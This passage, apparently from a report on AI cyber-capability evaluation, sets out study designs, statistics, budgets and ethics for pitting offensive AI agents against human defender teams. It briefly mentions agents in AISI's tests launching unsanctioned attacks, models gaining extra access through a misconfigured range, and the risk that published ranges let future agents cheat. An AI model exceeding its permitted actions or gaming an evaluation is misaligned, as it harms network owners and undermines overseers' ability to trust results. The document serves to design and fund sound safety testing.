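An open-weight agent, like an open-weight reference defender, would let others repeat the procedure years later. But publishing the range could help future agents cheat, so the organisers may prefer to leave a copy of it with a trusted institution and give other evaluators access on request.

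Results from small tests vary so much that organisers need to state what would count as agreement between a test and its repeat. Suppose an agent beats 9 of 12 teams, and another evaluator repeats the test with 12 new teams from the same population. With a weak prior, the agent has about a 97% chance of beating at least 5 of them. A drop to six wins, from 75% to 50%, would therefore not contradict the first result.

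### A worked design with 12 teams

An evaluator wants to know whether mid-sized insurance companies would find agent B harder to stop than agent A. She lists the companies that have their own security teams, invites them in random order and accepts the first 12 that agree. Each team plays one eight-hour match against each agent, on two different networks of similar difficulty.

Her main measure is safe hours, the time before the agent copies the customer database. If the agent never copies the database, the match counts as eight safe hours. In a pilot, the difference between a team's two matches had a standard deviation of about two hours. With 12 teams, she has roughly an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 1.8 hours. She fixes the number of teams at 12 and doesn't look at the results early. If a match is void, a new team replaces the old one and plays both matches.

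Either agent and either network can come first, so four schedules are possible. She randomly assigns three teams to each. The invented results are as follows.

| Team | First match | Safe hours | Second match | Safe hours | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, network 1 | 8.0 | B, network 2 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | A, network 1 | 6.0 | B, network 2 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | A, network 1 | 8.0 | B, network 2 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
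| 4 | B, network 1 | 2.5 | A, network 2 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | B, network 1 | 5.5 | A, network 2 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | B, network 1 | 3.0 | A, network 2 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | A, network 2 | 7.0 | B, network 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | A, network 2 | 8.0 | B, network 1 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 9 | A, network 2 | 4.5 | B, network 1 | 5.5 | −1.0 |
| 10 | B, network 2 | 3.0 | A, network 1 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 11 | B, network 2 | 4.0 | A, network 1 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
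| 12 | B, network 2 | 8.0 | A, network 1 | 8.0 | 0.0 |

The database stayed safe for an average of 6.9 hours against A and 4.8 against B, a difference of 2.1 hours. A paired t-test gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.3 hours for this difference. Teams kept the database safe half an hour longer in their second match, but this doesn't favour either agent, because each played first six times.

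For the permutation test, the evaluator keeps each team's network order and changes only which agent the team met first. Six teams started on network 1, and there were 20 ways to choose the three that met A first. The same is true of the six that started on network 2, so the draw could have produced 20 × 20 = 400 schedules. Six of these give a difference of at least 2.1 hours in either direction, so p is 0.015.

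The win records alone would have been inconclusive. A reached the database in 6 of 12 matches and B in 10 of 12. Four teams stopped A but not B, and no team did the reverse, so a sign test gives a p-value of 0.125. The evaluator can report that B reaches the data sooner against teams like these, but she would need more teams to show that it succeeds more often.

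## What a panel of human defenders costs

If each of the 12 insurance teams in the last example had six members, their 24 eight-hour matches would take 1,152 hours of defenders' time. A panel of six such teams, each facing two attackers for 16 hours at a time, would take the same. At an assumed $100 an hour, either panel would cost $115,200, excluding the cost of building networks and refereeing matches.

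### What the money pays for

| Type of cost | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Fixed | Range, scenario authors, written rules, software licences |
| Per team | Recruitment, security clearance, time to learn the network, debriefing |
| Per match | Defenders, referees, range engineers, and computing for the agent or pay for human attackers |

Costs that arise only once per team are easy to overlook. They make a team's second match cheaper than a new team's first, although what the defenders learned in their first match also affects the second. Defenders need clearance only if a government or developer treats the model or the range as secret, but getting it can delay a test by months.

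A test can run without human attackers, but an evaluator who then sees an agent win 4 of 12 matches can't tell whether professional attackers would have done better on the same network.

### The price of a range and its scenarios

UK government contracts give public prices for the largest fixed cost, the test environment. In a notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's contract register, the department that runs AISI agreed to pay £999,600 (about $1.3 million at an assumed $1.30 to the pound) for simulated company networks in which to test AI agents. Another Contracts Finder (2025) notice lists critical-infrastructure scenarios from Hack The Box at £590,500 (about $770,000). Both contracts included worked solutions, automatic graders and human baselines, but neither specification mentions defenders.

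Planning the attacks can also take a lot of work. Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that expert attackers spent up to 30 person-months on two attack paths for CIDeX 2025, a three-day Singaporean exercise. Their system, AEGIS, has full access to the network and uses language models to find possible attacks, test each one and link them into a path. They say it cut the work from months to days.

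Defenders at CIDeX rated the AEGIS scenarios about the same as the human-written ones for learning, engagement, believability and challenge. But the AEGIS attacks took over only 3 or 4 machines, while the human-written ones took over 11 and 28. Only 75 of the 129 people who experienced the AEGIS scenarios gave ratings.

An evaluator may not need to plan an attack path, since an attack agent finds its own. Someone still has to check that the network has a way in and no accidental shortcuts. AEGIS also helped with this check by finding open ports, default passwords and loose firewall rules that the organisers had not intended, before the exercise began. A similar check might have caught the misconfiguration that gave models extra access on Zero Energy.

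### A worked budget

Official wage data can replace the assumed $100. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* gives a median American wage of $62.11 an hour in May 2025. The Bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) reports that leave, insurance and other benefits make up 31.5% of the cost of full-time staff in private industry. Dividing the wage by the remaining 68.5% gives about $91 an hour, if analysts receive the average share of benefits.

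The same calculation gives $70 an hour for system administrators, $94 for network architects and $123 for computing managers. The managers' rate is a reasonable guide to the cost of experienced referees.

The budget below includes two referees per match, who each spend 16 hours watching and four hours scoring. One engineer spends 24 hours per match running and resetting the range. Each defender gets eight hours to learn the network and two hours for debriefing. Three engineers spend four weeks adapting an existing range.

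| Item | Hours | Hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders, 12 matches | 1,152 | $91 | $104,832 |
| Referees | 480 | $123 | $59,040 |
| Range engineer during matches | 288 | $70 | $20,160 |
| Defenders' preparation and debriefing | 360 | $91 | $32,760 |
| Adapting the range | 480 | $94 | $45,120 |
| Total | 2,760 | – | $261,912 |

The defenders' hours in matches account for only 40% of the total cost. An extra match costs $15,336 and an extra team $5,460. Using 12 teams for one match each, instead of six teams for two each, would therefore raise the total by 13%, though finding the extra teams is probably harder than paying them.

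The total is probably too low because it leaves out licences, clearance and recruitment, and assumes that outsiders cost no more per hour than employees. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals a flat $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a university network and asked them for at least ten hours of work, which comes to at most $200 an hour. At $200 an hour, the total for the defenders would be $426,720.

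The AI attacker would take up less than 1% of the budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per solve on Zero Energy is $168, and 12 runs at that price would cost about $2,000. Even if live opposition made the agent use ten times as many tokens, its computing would cost about a third as much as the referees.

Supervising an agent costs more than running it. Some versions of the agent that Lin and colleagues built cost $18 an hour to run. While agents worked, a researcher watched them constantly and a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. At $91 an hour each, those two people would cost ten times as much as the agent. An evaluator would be unwise to save money on supervision, because agents in AISI's tests launched unsanctioned attacks.

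Adding human attackers for comparison would be expensive mainly because the defenders would have to play again. Six more matches would cost $92,016, and three attackers in each, at $200 an hour, would add $57,600.

Large exercises and student competitions avoid most of these costs because others pay for the labour or it is unpaid. Qweary writes that the organisers of the 2026 Western Regional all volunteered, and that about 30 people served on its red team over the two days. If each attacker worked 16 hours, the team's time was worth about $44,000 at the analyst rate.

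Few budgets for the big military exercises are published, but a similar estimate is possible for Locked Shields. At $91 an hour, two eight-hour days for 4,000 people would cost $5.8 million. That American rate is too high for many of the 41 nations, but the estimate also leaves out months of preparation. Governments and employers pay most of the participants' salaries, so the organisers' own spending is a poor guide to the price of a paid panel.

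### Who could serve on the panel

| Source of defenders | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's employees | Available quickly and already sworn to secrecy | They soon know the range and the models |
| Contractors | Professional skill on agreed dates | High fees, and possible ties to the developer |
| Students | Low cost and new teams every year | Results may not apply to professionals |
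| Military reservists | Some do security work in civilian life and hold clearance | Their employers and units control their time |
| Standing panel | Trained and cleared in advance | Members learn from every test |
| A customer's own team | Normal colleagues, tools and habits | The firm has a stake in the result |

Defenders' availability may matter more than their price when a model is about to be released. Both UK range contracts took about three months to go from bidding deadline to start of work, longer than the 75 days between OpenAI's safety reports on its two Astra models. An evaluator who began hiring defenders when a developer offered access would probably miss the release, so the contracts need to be in place beforehand, with the dates left open.

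A standing panel of 36 people, each paid for two days a month, would solve this problem for about $629,000 a year and provide enough hours for six teams to face one new attacker each month. After a year, however, the panel would have faced 12 AI attackers, more than almost any real security team has. The evaluator could replace a few teams each quarter, but would then have to pay for recruitment and clearance again.

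Reservists and students are better suited to tests planned months ahead. Reservists could defend during a scheduled training period, and students after a competition, but neither group can easily rearrange their schedules when a developer changes a release date.

A customer's own team can immediately act on what it learns. AISI's engineers used several models to look for weaknesses in their own research platform and found one that took five linked steps to exploit, which they thought a routine review would probably have missed. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government account from June 2026, describes similar work in nine public organisations. The work produced 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens. Neither project was a contest against live defenders, and the £13,000 excludes the staff time spent checking the findings, which might have cost much more.

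### Conflicts of interest and the treatment of defenders

The company that builds a range shouldn't also supply the blue team, because its staff may know where the weaknesses are. The model's developer also shouldn't choose the defenders or see their logs during the test. Anthropic both competed at the Western Regional and logged other teams' use of Claude, which was reasonable for a student event that needed a sponsor. In a release test, the same arrangement would let the developer see how the defenders were catching its model.

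A match can also expose defenders' private information. At that event, an attacker stole student teams' conversations with Claude, which included questions about billing information. Organisers should therefore give defenders temporary accounts for the match and keep personal accounts off the range.

Defenders may be identifiable even if their names are removed from the results. Tung and colleagues removed names from their questionnaire but recorded each person's team, and judged that groups of 8 to 17 were large enough to prevent identification. A team of six gives less protection, especially if it has only one manager or one specialist in the company's cloud systems. An evaluator can publish each team's result under a code, but should keep the team's employer and its members' exact job histories private.

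Each defender has to consent, as well as the employer. Lin and colleagues obtained informed consent for screen recording and asked participants to accept the terms of an ethics review board. At CIDeX the questionnaire was voluntary and exercise leaders approved it as routine feedback, but soldiers and employees may find it hard to refuse a request that their superiors support. The evaluator should promise not to give individual scores to employers. Otherwise, an analyst could lose a promotion for missing an alert in a test, and colleagues who expect that might decline to take part.

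A flat fee is fairer than a bonus for each detection, which would encourage false alarms. Defenders should get the full fee even if a technical fault voids the match. If the organisers hid whether the attacker was an AI, they should reveal it in the debriefing and let defenders withdraw their data.

### Whether the money would buy more elsewhere

Automated tests give far more results for the same money. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models, or less than $2 a run. Under the budget above, $40,000 would pay for two matches against human defenders. Automated runs are the better use of the money for an evaluator who mainly wants to rank models.

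Harder undefended ranges are a more competitive alternative to human matches, because each new model can attempt them at little extra cost. A $1.3 million range costs $130,000 per model if ten models use it before it becomes too easy. Six matches against six new teams on an existing range cost about $125,000 per model. The two options therefore cost about the same if the new range lasts for ten models, but matches are much cheaper if the first model solves it, as happened with Zero Energy. Adding defenders to a solved range could also make it difficult again without months of construction.

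AI defenders cost only a few dollars a match, but evaluators need some human matches to learn how far the results apply to people.

The best use of the money depends on the decision. For OpenAI's Critical rating, which has no condition about live defenders, a harder range is the better purchase. A bank that is deciding whether to hire night staff needs human matches, and can estimate the most they could be worth:

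maximum value of the test = chance that it changes the decision × money saved by the change

Suppose the bank plans to have two analysts on duty for eight hours every night, at $531,440 a year, and thinks there is a 20% chance that matches would show the night shift is useless. The expected saving is $106,288 a year, so a $261,912 test would have to stay valid for about two and a half years to pay for itself. If 20 similar banks shared the cost, each would pay about $13,100 and recover it in about six weeks. A regulator or an industry group is therefore a more natural buyer than a single firm.

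Frequent model releases make it harder to justify testing every model this way. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* lists eight models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between November 2025 and April 2026. At that rate, using six new teams for each model would cost about $2 million a year and require 576 defenders a year. The tests would still miss some changes, since AISI notes that its estimates can change noticeably with later versions of the same model.

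A cheaper plan would be to test every version of the agent against AI defenders and use human defenders only for a particular reason, such as a sudden jump in the agent's success rate or a developer's plan to give many more users access. Two tests a year with human defenders, each with six new teams and one attacker, would cost about $250,000. These tests couldn't inform a release decision due in two weeks unless the defenders were already under contract.
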